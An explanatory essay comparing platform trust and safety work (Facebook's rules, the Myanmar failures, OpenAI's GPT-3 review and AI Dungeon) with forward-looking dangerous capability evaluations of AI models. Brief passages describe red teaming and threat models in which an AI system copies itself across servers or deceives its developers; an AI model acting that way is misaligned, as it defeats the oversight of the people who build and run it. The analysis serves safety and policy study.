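# Trust and Safety Teams in AI Labs and the Assessment of Capabilities That Have Not Yet Caused Harm

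## What trust and safety teams do, and what a forward-looking capability assessment is

Trust and safety teams in online companies write rules of use, detect breaches and act on them. This work began at websites and social media platforms, where staff deal with spam, fraud, harassment, hate speech and images of child abuse. From about 2020, companies that build large AI models (AI labs) adopted many of the same methods and hired some of the same people, since users could abuse their products too. The labs later began to publish another kind of safety work, dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something severely harmful, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, even if no one has ever used it that way.

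Trust and safety teams mostly start from abuse that has already happened, while a dangerous capability evaluation has to start from harm that has not yet occurred. Whether people trained in trust and safety could have produced these evaluations, or whether the labs needed other people and methods, depends on what each kind of work involves.

### The enforcement loop

In the early days of the internet, as Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan recount in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, network administrators and volunteers dealt with harassment and copyright disputes. From about 2004, the growing social media services began to write content policies and enforce them centrally. The field now has a membership body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), whose *What We Do* describes its members as the people who develop and enforce the principles and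 policies that define acceptable behaviour and content online. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, a study based on interviews with 47 current and former professionals, point out that most people in the field are not content moderators, and that the work extends to marketplaces, dating apps and smart home devices. All of this work concerns what people do to one another, and *Teaching Trust and Safety*, a set of university course materials from the Trust & Safety Teaching Consortium, defines the field by "harm from interpersonal abuse in digital spaces".

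Trust and safety teams do their day-to-day work in a cycle called the enforcement loop. They write a rule, receive reports of possible violations or detect them, review the cases, apply sanctions, measure the results and revise the rule. For example, someone might post on a social network that a bank owes its customers a refund, with a link to a fake login page that collects passwords.

The network first needs a rule against this. Companies publish such rules as a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses or content that staff use to judge breaches. According to TSPA's *Policy Development*, a young company's first rules are usually simple and may follow precedents set by more mature companies, and a legal or policy team takes them over as the company grows.

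Next, a user who recognises the trick may report the post, or a classifier (a model trained to label text or images, in this case as fraud or not fraud) may flag it. A moderator then compares the post with the rule, and perhaps checks the link and the account's other posts. If the post breaks the rule, the moderator chooses a sanction. The TSPA curriculum describes many, from deleting content and suspending accounts to withholding payments and, for serious crimes, referring the case to the police. Here the network would probably delete the post, ban the account and block the link, so that copies of the post stop working too.

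Teams then measure the results. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, regularly publishes an enforcement report, and its *Sharing results* explains the figures. They include how many items the company acted on, how many of those decisions users appealed, and prevalence, the estimated percentage of views that are of rule-breaking content. Managers also check the reviewers. One method is to send already decided cases back through the queue to see whether reviewers get them right, though TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* warns that older cases may not reflect the new situations reviewers are seeing.

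The scammers adapt by hiding the link inside a picture or asking victims to send a private message instead. Policy staff then amend the rule, engineers retrain the classifier on the posts that moderators removed, and the scammers adapt again.

Learning from enforcement decisions works well because every decision concerns a real case, appeals reveal mistakes, and the method can handle millions of posts. But nearly all the evidence comes from rules that have already been broken, so a social network usually can't learn what a new kind of scam looks like until someone has tried it there or another company has encountered it.

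### Reactive, proactive and predictive

People in trust and safety use the word "proactive" in a way that can mislead outsiders. In the TSPA curriculum, enforcement is reactive if it follows a report and proactive if the company finds the content before anyone reports it, often using AI. In both cases the rule already exists, and usually the type of abuse does too. TSPA advises that proactive enforcement suits abuse that is severe, disruptive and clearly defined, and adds that AI "never identifies all novel forms" of it.

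Meta turns the idea into a number. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) gives the formula:

proactive rate = items acted on that Meta found before a user report ÷ all items acted on

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% when the company began to publish it to more than 97% by 2021, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). That is a large improvement in speed and in the burden on users, but it is not evidence of foresight, because the rate leaves out posts that nobody caught. If a network removes 1,000 scam posts and found 970 of them itself, its proactive rate is 97%, even if another 5,000 scams of an unfamiliar type are still online. Meta acknowledges this gap and prefers prevalence for that reason. But prevalence also misses some posts, since reviewers can only count a post as a breach if a rule already covers it.

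Other parts of the field look further ahead. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) lists "Reactive Enforcement vs. Proactive Product Design" among the main tradeoffs in trust and safety, where "proactive" means designing a product to make abuse harder. Members of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, commit to identifying content and conduct risks during product development. The UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety* finds that companies increasingly involve these teams earlier in product development. A team that asks, before a payment feature launches, how thieves might use it is doing something close to forecasting.

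Aviation safety has more exact terms for these differences. The 2013 edition of the *Safety Management Manual* from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, distinguishes three ways to find a hazard. Reactive work investigates past accidents and incidents. Proactive work uses audits, evaluations and staff reports to find hazards already present in current operations. Predictive work gathers data and analyses the system and its surroundings to identify possible future harms. For example, if a runway floods, investigating why an aircraft slid off it is reactive, and finding its blocked drains in an audit before any aircraft has slid is proactive. Working out how a heavier type of aircraft, due next year, will brake on it in the rain is predictive.

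In these terms, the scam classifier is at best proactive, because it searches current traffic for a hazard the company already knows about. A dangerous capability evaluation is closer to the predictive end.

Prediction is hard even in aviation. The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual*, from 2018, names only the reactive and proactive methods as the main ones and leaves prediction to the analysis of trends in safety data. According to ICAO guidance on human performance, organisations more often collect detailed safety data only after something has gone wrong. In the 2018 manual's sample table for rating likelihood, an event "not known to have occurred" gets the second-lowest of five ratings, and in the sample matrix even a catastrophic event with that rating is "tolerable". ICAO offers the tables only as examples and tells operators to consider all foreseeable scenarios. Rating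 unprecedented events as unlikely still makes sense for airlines, because after decades of recorded flights the absence of a certain kind of accident is real evidence that it is rare. An AI model released last month has no such record, so the absence of a disaster is hardly evidence that one is unlikely.

### The parts of a dangerous capability evaluation

Since 2023, some AI developers have published policies on how they test for severe risks. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The evaluations they call for have five parts: a threat model, a test, a comparison with existing tools, a capability threshold and a decision. A simplified, invented example from computer security shows how these parts fit together.

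A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by which steps, and what help they would need. For example, a person with basic programming skills who wants to steal files from a company must find a weakness in its network, write code that exploits it, move from the first computer to the one that holds the files, and copy them without raising an alarm. If most people with basic skills get stuck at writing the code, help from an AI model would matter at that step, and the evaluation should measure that help.

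For the test, the lab builds practice networks and hides a code word in each, so that reporting the word proves the attacker got in. The first network has an old flaw with public instructions for exploiting it. The second has a similar flaw, but the instructions need adapting. Breaking into the third requires combining several flaws, and the fourth has a flaw that nobody has publicly described. If testers made too little effort, the model would look weaker than it is, so they give it suitable tools and many attempts, and may use a version not yet trained to refuse such requests. In December 2025, seven of the twelve policies that METR compared included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in this way.

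The comparison measures uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the tools they already have. The lab could recruit forty volunteers with basic skills, give them all a search engine and ordinary security software, and give half of them the model as well. If three of the twenty without the model get into the third network and nine of the twenty with it do, the uplift is 30 percentage points. With groups this small, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one trial in twelve even if the model made no difference. Many evaluations score the model alone, which costs less but means that evaluators must estimate the uplift by judgement.

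A lab must also decide what counts as an existing tool. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A fixed baseline matters because a lab that compared each model only with last year's models could report a small increase in capability each time while the total increase kept growing.

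A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer commits to stronger protections. In this example, the threshold might be that half of the novices who have the model get into the third network. Nine of the twenty succeeded, which is just short, so the lab has to decide what to do about a near miss in a small sample. If the model had reached the threshold, the lab would have had to add stronger safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account bans) and tighter security for the model's files. It might also have had to pause, since nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development.

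A forward-looking assessment is meant to work before any crime has taken place, so labs have no real cases to check its results against. The makers of a scam classifier, by contrast, soon learn how good it is because it is used on new scams. If the threat model is wrong, perhaps because real thieves get stuck at a different step from the one tested, a lab can run the evaluation correctly and still learn little about the danger. A high score also doesn't predict that anyone will use the capability.

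Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, can serve either policy enforcement or capability assessment. It extends enforcement to the period before release when testers try to make a model produce text that the usage policy forbids, and it measures a capability when they try to find out whether the model can break into a network at all.

### Harm by people and harm by the system

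AI safety problems also differ in who causes the harm. Stamos (2026) uses this as one of his criteria for sorting them in *AI Safety Part I*, slides for a Stanford University course on trust and safety. In misuse, which he equates with trust and safety, a human causes the harm using AI as a tool, as in fraud with faked video. In problems of alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), the AI system itself causes the harm. His other two categories are accidents, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, and effects on society at large, such as mass job losses.

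The enforcement loop fits misuse because there is a person to report, investigate and ban. It works much less well for an AI system that pursues the wrong goals, because its users may notice nothing to report and banning an account does not change the model.

The work of trust and safety teams overlaps with capability evaluation. Stamos classes OpenAI's testing for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as misuse, alongside deepfake fraud, and places only its testing for autonomy with the dangers from AI itself. The threat models that METR found to be common divide similarly. Weapons assistance and cyberattacks both involve a malicious person, but an AI system could copy itself across servers or deceive its developers without one. Much of what these evaluations cover is therefore misuse that has not happened yet, and people who have spent years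 studying criminals and trolls ought to have something to offer. Stamos's slides credit the trust and safety community with decades of experience of problems that the AI safety field "is just discovering". He teaches trust and safety, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but the claim is reasonable.

### Four rival explanations

There are four plausible reasons why a trust and safety team did not assess a capability before it caused harm: the habits of enforcement work, the team's mandate, a lack of scientific expertise, and a business strategy of learning from release. Several of these can apply at once, so the most useful cases for telling them apart are those in which one changes while the others stay the same. The absence of a published assessment is weak evidence for any of them, because a lab may have made assessments that it never published. Platform companies long kept the details of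 trust and safety work confidential, as Badiei and colleagues describe.

According to the explanation from habit, people who have spent years enforcing rules look for a rule and a breach, and do not think to ask about an ability that nobody has abused. Evidence for this would be a team that had the authority, money and experts to look ahead but kept counting forbidden outputs. The explanation would be weaker if platform veterans described a harm in detail before the first incident.

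Perhaps nobody has asked trust and safety teams to assess capabilities that have not yet caused harm. A team's mandate is what its managers or the law require of it, and Shulruff and Menking found that trust and safety professionals have responsibility but limited autonomy. If mandate explains the work these teams do, the same people should produce different work soon after a new law or a new instruction from managers. Mandate and habit are easy to confuse, because a team that has had one task for ten years will have formed habits around it. Timing helps to distinguish them, since an instruction can change in a day and habits take longer.

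Expertise is the most concrete of the four explanations. Of the 47 people Shulruff and Menking interviewed, 27 mentioned what they had studied: eight political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science, four law, two the humanities, and two media or communications. None named biology, chemistry or physics. The sample is small, and the interviewers did not ask everyone about education, but one would not expect a group like this to design a test of laboratory skills. If expertise is the obstacle, the gap should be widest for biological weapons, narrower for hacking, and narrowest for fraud and propaganda, which platform staff know well. Evidence that weapons testing began only once scientists arrived would support this explanation. Evidence that trust and safety staff had commissioned the scientists themselves would weaken it.

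The last explanation places the cause with the company's leaders rather than the trust and safety team. Iterative deployment means releasing successive models to limited or growing groups of users and learning from what happens. In the pipeline that Stamos attributes to every major lab, monitoring of live use feeds back into training, so some learning from release is normal even at labs that also test beforehand. This explanation therefore requires signs that leaders treated release as a substitute for testing in advance, not just signs of monitoring. Examples would be a decision to launch before running tests that staff had proposed, or a lack of such tests by both the lab's researchers and its enforcement staff. A lab that released its models in stages and still tested for dangerous capabilities before each stage would be evidence against this explanation.

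## Facebook, 2008–2018: how rules and reports became the method

### From one page to eighty

In 2009, Facebook's moderators worked from a single page of instructions that listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, without explaining why. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018), a legal study that draws on leaked manuals and interviews with platform staff, found that training had consisted mostly of one rule of thumb: if a post makes you feel bad, take it down.

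Dave Willner replaced that page with the company's first systematic rules. He had joined Facebook in 2008 to help users reset their passwords, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He worked out the logic behind the existing list and his own experience, and turned it into tests that required as little judgement as possible. His first draft, from 2009, ran to about 15,000 words. He expected that forty college students asked to delete all racist speech would disagree about what was racist. The moderators were also becoming more varied, because Facebook opened offices in Dublin in 2009 and in Hyderabad, India, in 2010. Willner wanted the same decision on a post whoever reviewed it, and he compared the drafting to technical writing. For example, moderators can delete photos of orange hats more consistently than photos of ugly clothes, because they may disagree about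 which clothes are ugly.

For the rule on violent threats, Jud Hoffman, then Facebook's global policy manager, and his team listed four details that a threat might contain: a time, a place, a method and a target. Moderators removed posts with three of them. A threat to stab a named woman at a frat party counts as credible because it has a method, a target and a place. A contractor's manual also required that the threat be possible to carry out, so it listed a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve as not credible, even though that threat has a time, a method and a target.

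The rules grew through many such exceptions. At YouTube, staff removed an untitled video of a man being beaten, then learned that he was an Egyptian protester and that the video was evidence of a human rights abuse. They restored it and wrote another exception to the rule against violence. Klonick found as many exceptions as rules in the Facebook manual, which a moderator had leaked from the contractor oDesk. Moderators had to remove photos of internal organs but could leave up crushed heads "as long as no insides are showing". Between one version and the next, the editors revised the rules on animal insides, bodily fluids, photoshopped images, and the flags of Kurdistan and of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. Most of these entries probably came from arguments about particular posts.

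Past decisions therefore worked as a kind of precedent, but only for the people who wrote the rules. They studied earlier decisions and picked examples to illustrate each rule. Moderators applied the resulting manual and, unlike common-law judges, did not look up earlier decisions and reason from them. By the time Klonick wrote, the internal rules were more than eighty pages long.

New cases reached the rule writers through user reports, government requests, press coverage and complaints from civil society groups. Users reported more than a million items a day, most of which broke no rule. Moderators rarely searched for published content on their own initiative unless it concerned terrorism. Bad publicity could bring quick changes. In 2017, after a video of a murder in Cleveland stayed on Facebook for over an hour, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would hire 3,000 more moderators,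 an increase of two-thirds.

### Why sorting posts became the hard part

Willner came to think that choosing the rules was easier than applying them. In a talk at Harvard in March 2024, which Iyer published in *Transcript* (2024), he argued that platforms fail mainly at classification, or sorting each item under the right rule. Few people object to mothers posting breastfeeding photos, for example, but to allow them, moderators around the world must all distinguish breastfeeding from other nudity in the same way.

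Willner's most striking evidence concerned images of child sexual abuse. Facebook was helping to build the databases behind PhotoDNA, software that gives each known image a numerical fingerprint and blocks matching uploads, even if someone has altered the picture. Somebody had to decide which images belonged in those databases. Facebook asked twelve full-time employees, each with a year's experience of this work, to sort images independently into those they would report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, and those they would not. They agreed about 40% of the time, and he said that agreement was lower on most other subjects.

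He did not define agreement, but he probably meant the share of images on which all twelve gave the same answer. With only two possible answers, even a six–six split on every image would leave 45% of pairs in agreement, so 40% cannot be an average over pairs. Even if each person had independently chosen the right answer 93% of the time, all twelve would have agreed on only about 42% of the images (0.93 to the twelfth power). The 40% figure is his recollection, not a published result. It is compatible with careful staff who each made a few mistakes, but that is not reassuring for a company with thousands of moderators, most of them less experienced.

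Classifiers had the same problem, because platforms trained them to predict which label a human moderator would choose. They also needed thousands or tens of thousands of labelled examples. Whenever a policy changed, the company had to retrain its moderators, wait for them to label enough posts under the new rule, and then retrain the classifier. As a result, Willner said, the classifiers often did not match the company's current rules.

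A system like this cannot process a harm that has no past examples, because users can't report it, moderators have nothing to label, and the databases hold no fingerprint of it. A policy writer could still imagine the harm and write a rule against it, but would have no cases for checking whether moderators understood the wording. Even for familiar abuse, Willner compared writing policy to astrology, because writers had to guess how moderators would react to their words. Relying on past cases was a minor handicap for most of Facebook's work, since spam, nudity and bullying supplied plenty of examples every hour, but it is a serious one when a single case would be a disaster.

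Large language models have since removed part of this obstacle. In 2022, after he had moved to OpenAI, Willner and a couple of engineers gave GPT-4 a written policy and asked it to use the policy to classify content. Within a week or two, its decisions matched his own more than 90% of the time. This shows only agreement with one expert on cases he chose, so it doesn't prove that the decisions were right. Even so, the method lets a company start enforcing a rule against an unfamiliar abuse on the day someone writes the rule, without first collecting thousands of examples, though someone still has to think of the abuse.

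### The limits of a clean sample

Prevalence figures do not depend on users' reports, because reviewers check a random sample whether or not anyone has complained. But even a large sample can miss a rare abuse.

Suppose a company draws 100,000 random conversations from its service and finds none that breaks a certain rule. If the true share of such conversations is p, the probability that a sample of n conversations contains none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest share that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set this probability to 5%:

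(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a sample of 100,000, the upper bound is 0.003%. If the service carries a billion conversations, up to 30,000 could break the rule. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every breach. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 60,000.

A company might accept 30,000 unwanted advertisements in a billion conversations, but not 30,000 sets of usable instructions for a nerve agent. To lower the bound to 30 cases in a billion, the company would have to review 100 million conversations. At a thousand decisions a day per reviewer, the workload Willner used as an illustration, that would take about 400 people a full year.

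Suppose reviewers read all billion conversations, make no mistakes and find nothing. The company then knows that nobody abused the current product in this way during that period. Perhaps no user thought of it, or some tried and failed because the product could not do what they wanted. If the next version can do it, the earlier result offers no protection. The same applies when a product changes little but reaches a new population, as Facebook did in Myanmar.

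### Myanmar

In 2012, only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The next year the government opened the telephone market to foreign companies. The price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By mid-2018, about 20 million of Myanmar's roughly 50 million people used Facebook. Even an exact count of hate speech in Burmese in 2012 would have been nearly useless for predicting what followed.

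People who knew Myanmar did warn Facebook. Fighting in 2012 between Buddhists and the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in western Myanmar, had killed scores of people and displaced 140,000, and abuse of the Rohingya was already appearing on Facebook. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying online hate speech in Myanmar, raised the problem with a Facebook vice president at the company's headquarters. Matt Schissler, a doctoral student, talked with Facebook officials from March to December 2014. He and other activists gave them specific examples, including a page in Burmese whose title called for the genocide of Muslims. Facebook removed that page.

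In July 2014, false rumours on Facebook and elsewhere that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman set off riots in Mandalay that killed two men. The government briefly blocked the site. Schissler gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015, and David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, gave one there in May. Madden showed a doctored picture of the country's de facto leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, in a Muslim headscarf, which was meant to turn Buddhists against her.

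Facebook had almost nobody who could read the posts they were describing. Reuters tracked the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers up to June 2018, and *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), by a Facebook product policy manager, gave the company's figure for November.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
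|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | not known | not known |
| Early 2015 | 2 | not known | not known |
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | about 20 million (mid-2018) | 200,000 |

An outside contractor in Manila reviewed posts from Myanmar, and its first reviewers spoke English. One former worker recalled that when the team could not read a possible case of hate speech, they told Facebook they did not know the language. The form for reporting posts was also in English, which few people in Myanmar spoke. One user reported a photo of an aid worker in a post that called him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photo did not break its rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the user had reported the photo but not the comment above it, and Facebook eventually removed the post.

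In 2017 Myanmar's army drove some 700,000 Rohingya out of the country, in what the United Nations described as a campaign of killings, mass rape and arson. In August 2018 Reuters and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on Facebook attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims, some of them six years old. Facebook's rules already banned "violent or dehumanising speech" about ethnic groups. The company agreed that all the posts Reuters showed it broke those rules, and removed them.

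In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the UN's fact-finding mission, said that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's report of 27 August called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months, according to Euronews (2018). CyberScoop reported that Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief the same day, along with dozens of pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed. From the mission's detailed findings, published in September, The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) highlighted the case of a human rights worker whose would-be killers were using the site. The threat rule already covered calls to murder a specific person,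 so a new rule would not have helped.

Facebook also hired BSR, a non-profit consultancy on corporate responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) concludes that Facebook was directly linked to the harm through what its users did, but did not itself cause or contribute to it, and that the relationship between posts and offline violence is not fully understood. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), on an international law blog, called the assessment anodyne compared with the UN's findings. BSR kept editorial control, but Facebook paid for the work and supplied some of the information. The assessment's findings on enforcement are still hard to dismiss. It found that civil society organisations had been raising concerns since 2012, and that local people thought the rules were largely fit for purpose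 but poorly enforced.

### Method, staffing or incentive

Facebook admitted that it had been too slow and gave mainly practical reasons. Su (2018), a Facebook product manager, explained in the post *Update on Myanmar* that users rarely reported bad content in Burmese because of faults in the reporting tools, problems with fonts and unfamiliarity with the rules. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese text in Zawgyi, a local system, instead of the international standard, Unicode, so their owners could not properly read Facebook's instructions and Facebook's software had trouble reading their posts. Su concluded that "we can't rely on reports alone to catch bad content".

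Facebook's method explains a lot. A company that waits for reports will see few problems in places where people can't easily report them, and if it hires reviewers to match the number of reports, it will hire few there. Former reviewers told Reuters that they never searched for hate speech themselves and worked through a queue made up mostly of users' reports. Classifiers were little help at first, and BSR's interviewees doubted there was enough Burmese material to train them. But the method does not explain why warnings that arrived by other routes had so little effect. By May 2015, Facebook officials had heard about the problem from a filmmaker, a researcher, an entrepreneur and the government of Myanmar.

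The shortage of staff better explains much of the delay. Willner argues that people are too quick to blame greed or indifference for bad moderation, when the real problem is that classification is so hard. That may be true when twelve experienced colleagues disagree about the same images, but disagreement wasn't the problem when Facebook had one Burmese speaker for a whole country. After Facebook hired more reviewers and improved its detection software, its proactive rate for hate speech in Myanmar rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, when the company acted on about 64,000 items. The rate doesn't measure how much hate speech remained, but its rise suggests that Facebook could have worked much faster.

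Facebook could also have afforded the staff earlier. Reviewers in Kuala Lumpur, where the contractor moved the work in 2016, earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, so a hundred of them would have earned at most $1.2 million a year. Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion. The contractor's fees and equipment would have added to the bill, and Burmese speakers were hard to recruit in Manila, which was one reason for the move. But neither problem explains the years between the first warnings and the 2018 hiring.

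The remaining explanation for Facebook's slow response in Myanmar is its incentives, or at least its priorities. Facebook gained millions of users there and faced few consequences for neglecting them until the UN and the US Senate took an interest. In April 2018 Zuckerberg claimed in an interview that Facebook's systems had detected inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Six local groups replied in an open letter that "your system, in this case, was us", and he apologised. The same month he promised senators dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers. One of BSR's interviewees thought that Facebook acted only after the letter attracted attention. The timing is consistent with that, though Facebook had set up a dedicated Myanmar team earlier that year, and nobody outside the company knows how its managers weighed the consequences.

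More recent evidence suggests that a lack of tools is only part of the problem. About a decade after the campaigns against the Rohingya, the advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for a year and found 612 posts with hate speech serious enough to act on. Half of the posts it found on Facebook disappeared during the monitoring, but most of the rest stayed up even after the group reported them and appealed.

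Hate speech and incitement were not new, and Facebook's rules already covered them, so none of this shows that its moderators were unable to foresee a new kind of harm. The closest thing to a gap in the rules was false news. The Mandalay riots showed in 2014 that a false rumour could get people killed, and Madden showed staff another example in 2015, but Facebook did not ban misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence until 2018.

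BSR's assessment covered harms further in the future than the moderators considered. Its staff interviewed about 60 people, including activists and members of groups at risk, and for each possible harm estimated how many people it could affect, how badly, whether it could be undone, and how likely it was over the next five years. They warned that the 2020 election could become a flashpoint and that hate speech might move to WhatsApp, where encryption makes it harder to find. They also advised Facebook to draw up several scenarios for the country's future and prepare for each. Facebook commissioned the assessment only after 700,000 people had fled. The work took five months and relied on outside consultants and a framework from human rights law rather than on users' reports or labelled posts.

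## OpenAI's GPT-3 service, 2020–2022: platform methods in an AI lab

### Approval before launch

Unlike Facebook, which wrote most of its rules after opening its site to the public, OpenAI worried about misuse before it had any paying customers. In 2019 it announced that its text generator, GPT-2, was too dangerous to release, partly because people could use it to write fake news, but it released the model later that year. Wired's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) reports that two recent master's graduates had recreated the software by then. OpenAI justified the release by saying that awareness of the risks had grown and that it had seen no evidence of misuse.

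In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to a stronger model, GPT-3. Customers used it through an API, which let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) said the service would help pay for research, spare customers the expense of running a very large model, and let the company respond to misuse. OpenAI could cut off a customer's access but could not recall a model it had published.

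The announcement briefly listed banned uses, including harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). OpenAI admitted it could not anticipate every consequence, so it started with a limited group of users. By September 2020, every customer had to pass a review before an application could go live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended it was, who the users would be, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI considered an application safer if it kept a person in the loop, limited the length of the text, stayed on one topic or filtered the results.

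OpenAI's review of customers' applications was more like an app store's, where staff check each app before anyone can download it, than Facebook's moderation, since ordinary Facebook posts appear without approval. The review meant that someone considered abuse before it occurred, which was a step towards prediction. But reviewers assessed each customer's plans rather than what GPT-3 could do, so they could approve a homework helper and reject a spam tool that would have run on the same model.

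Rules about the text itself came later. Steven Adler joined OpenAI to manage product safety in December 2020, when the company had about 180 staff. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalls that OpenAI did not yet have a content policy. The terms of service ruled out obvious abuses such as illegal surveillance, but the company had not decided where to draw the line on erotica or violent hatred of a group. His job was to help decide which uses were acceptable, write the policies, work out how to spot violations and choose how to respond, which is almost exactly the enforcement loop.

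Adler's tools were poor. He calls OpenAI's content filter, which gave each text a score, "really, really inaccurate". One of his first projects was to change the score at which the filter flagged a text. A lower cut-off catches more bad text but also flags more innocent text, and he found settings that caught more of the bad while flagging less of the innocent. Engineers were scarce, so he looked for small gains like this one.

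### AI Dungeon

The first serious test came from Latitude, a Utah start-up that OpenAI had used in its marketing. In Latitude's online adventure game, AI Dungeon, the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. The game launched in December 2019 on an earlier OpenAI model and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. In April 2021, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), a new OpenAI monitoring system revealed that some players were getting the game to produce sexual stories involving children.

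OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude rushed out a filter that some players said blocked them from mentioning an "8-year-old laptop", and its staff began reading private stories that the filter flagged. Many players revolted. Latitude stopped the manual reading in August 2021 and later changed its main AI supplier.

Latitude's own account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, differs on who noticed first. Latitude claims that it learned of such published stories in early 2021 and told OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit them. If so, OpenAI had no explicit rule against one of the most widely condemned kinds of content until Latitude reported a case. This is consistent with Adler's recollection that OpenAI had no content policy a few months earlier.

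Latitude also found unsafe material in the text it had used to adapt the model to the game, and says that OpenAI's underlying model contained some too. The software therefore sometimes introduced the forbidden content itself, and Latitude banned players for words they had not written. Moderators on a social network can hold the author of a post responsible, but in this case the software had written part of the text.

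OpenAI could have foreseen this incident with little effort. From the game's early months, when it ran on an older model than GPT-3, players had said publicly that the software sometimes put children into sexual scenes. OpenAI had also written in September 2020 that open-ended applications were especially prone to misuse, and players of this game could type anything. Yet OpenAI, which required most customers to use its filters, had not required Latitude to do so. Wired does not explain the exemption. The filters blocked sexual content, which many players wanted. When one player searched 188,000 stories for sexually explicit words, 31% contained some. OpenAI's failure to act on what it could have foreseen looks more like a business decision than a habit of mind.

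The incident led OpenAI to change its rules. In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of his *New York Times* essay, Adler recounts that the company debated for months and then banned erotic uses altogether. By his account, the main concern was that some users formed intense emotional attachments to chatbots, which OpenAI had no safe way to manage. This harm went beyond the original incident, and OpenAI had not been looking for it.

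### Training a classifier on live traffic

OpenAI introduced a better filter in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built. The team sorted undesired text into five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They added separate labels for the worst forms of three of these: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens violence, and extremely graphic violence.

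Much of the work resembled Facebook's. External annotators labelled samples by following written instructions, and regular meetings about disputed cases led to clearer definitions and more examples. Accuracy was a poor measure of the annotators' work because undesired text was rare. Only about 0.17% of a random sample was hateful, so an annotator who never marked anything as hateful would have been right 99.8% of the time. Auditors instead rechecked twenty samples in each category: ten that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model rated as probably undesired.

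The rarity of harmful text also made the classifier hard to train. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hate with threats. The researchers used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose the next examples for people to label. They drew a large random sample of customers' text, masked personal information and scored the text with the classifier. They then picked some samples at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Annotators labelled these, the researchers retrained the classifier, and the cycle repeated.

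To measure the benefit of active learning, OpenAI ran three rounds with it and three with random selection. In each round, it scored 500,000 samples and selected about 2,000 for labelling. Around 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired, against 3.4% of those chosen at random. At the measured rates, a batch of 2,000 would contain about 13 examples of hate with threats under active learning and fewer than one under random selection.

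Another experiment compared training sets, using a test set drawn from live traffic. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier finds rare cases without raising false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores roughly the category's share of the test set.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 live examples |
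|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

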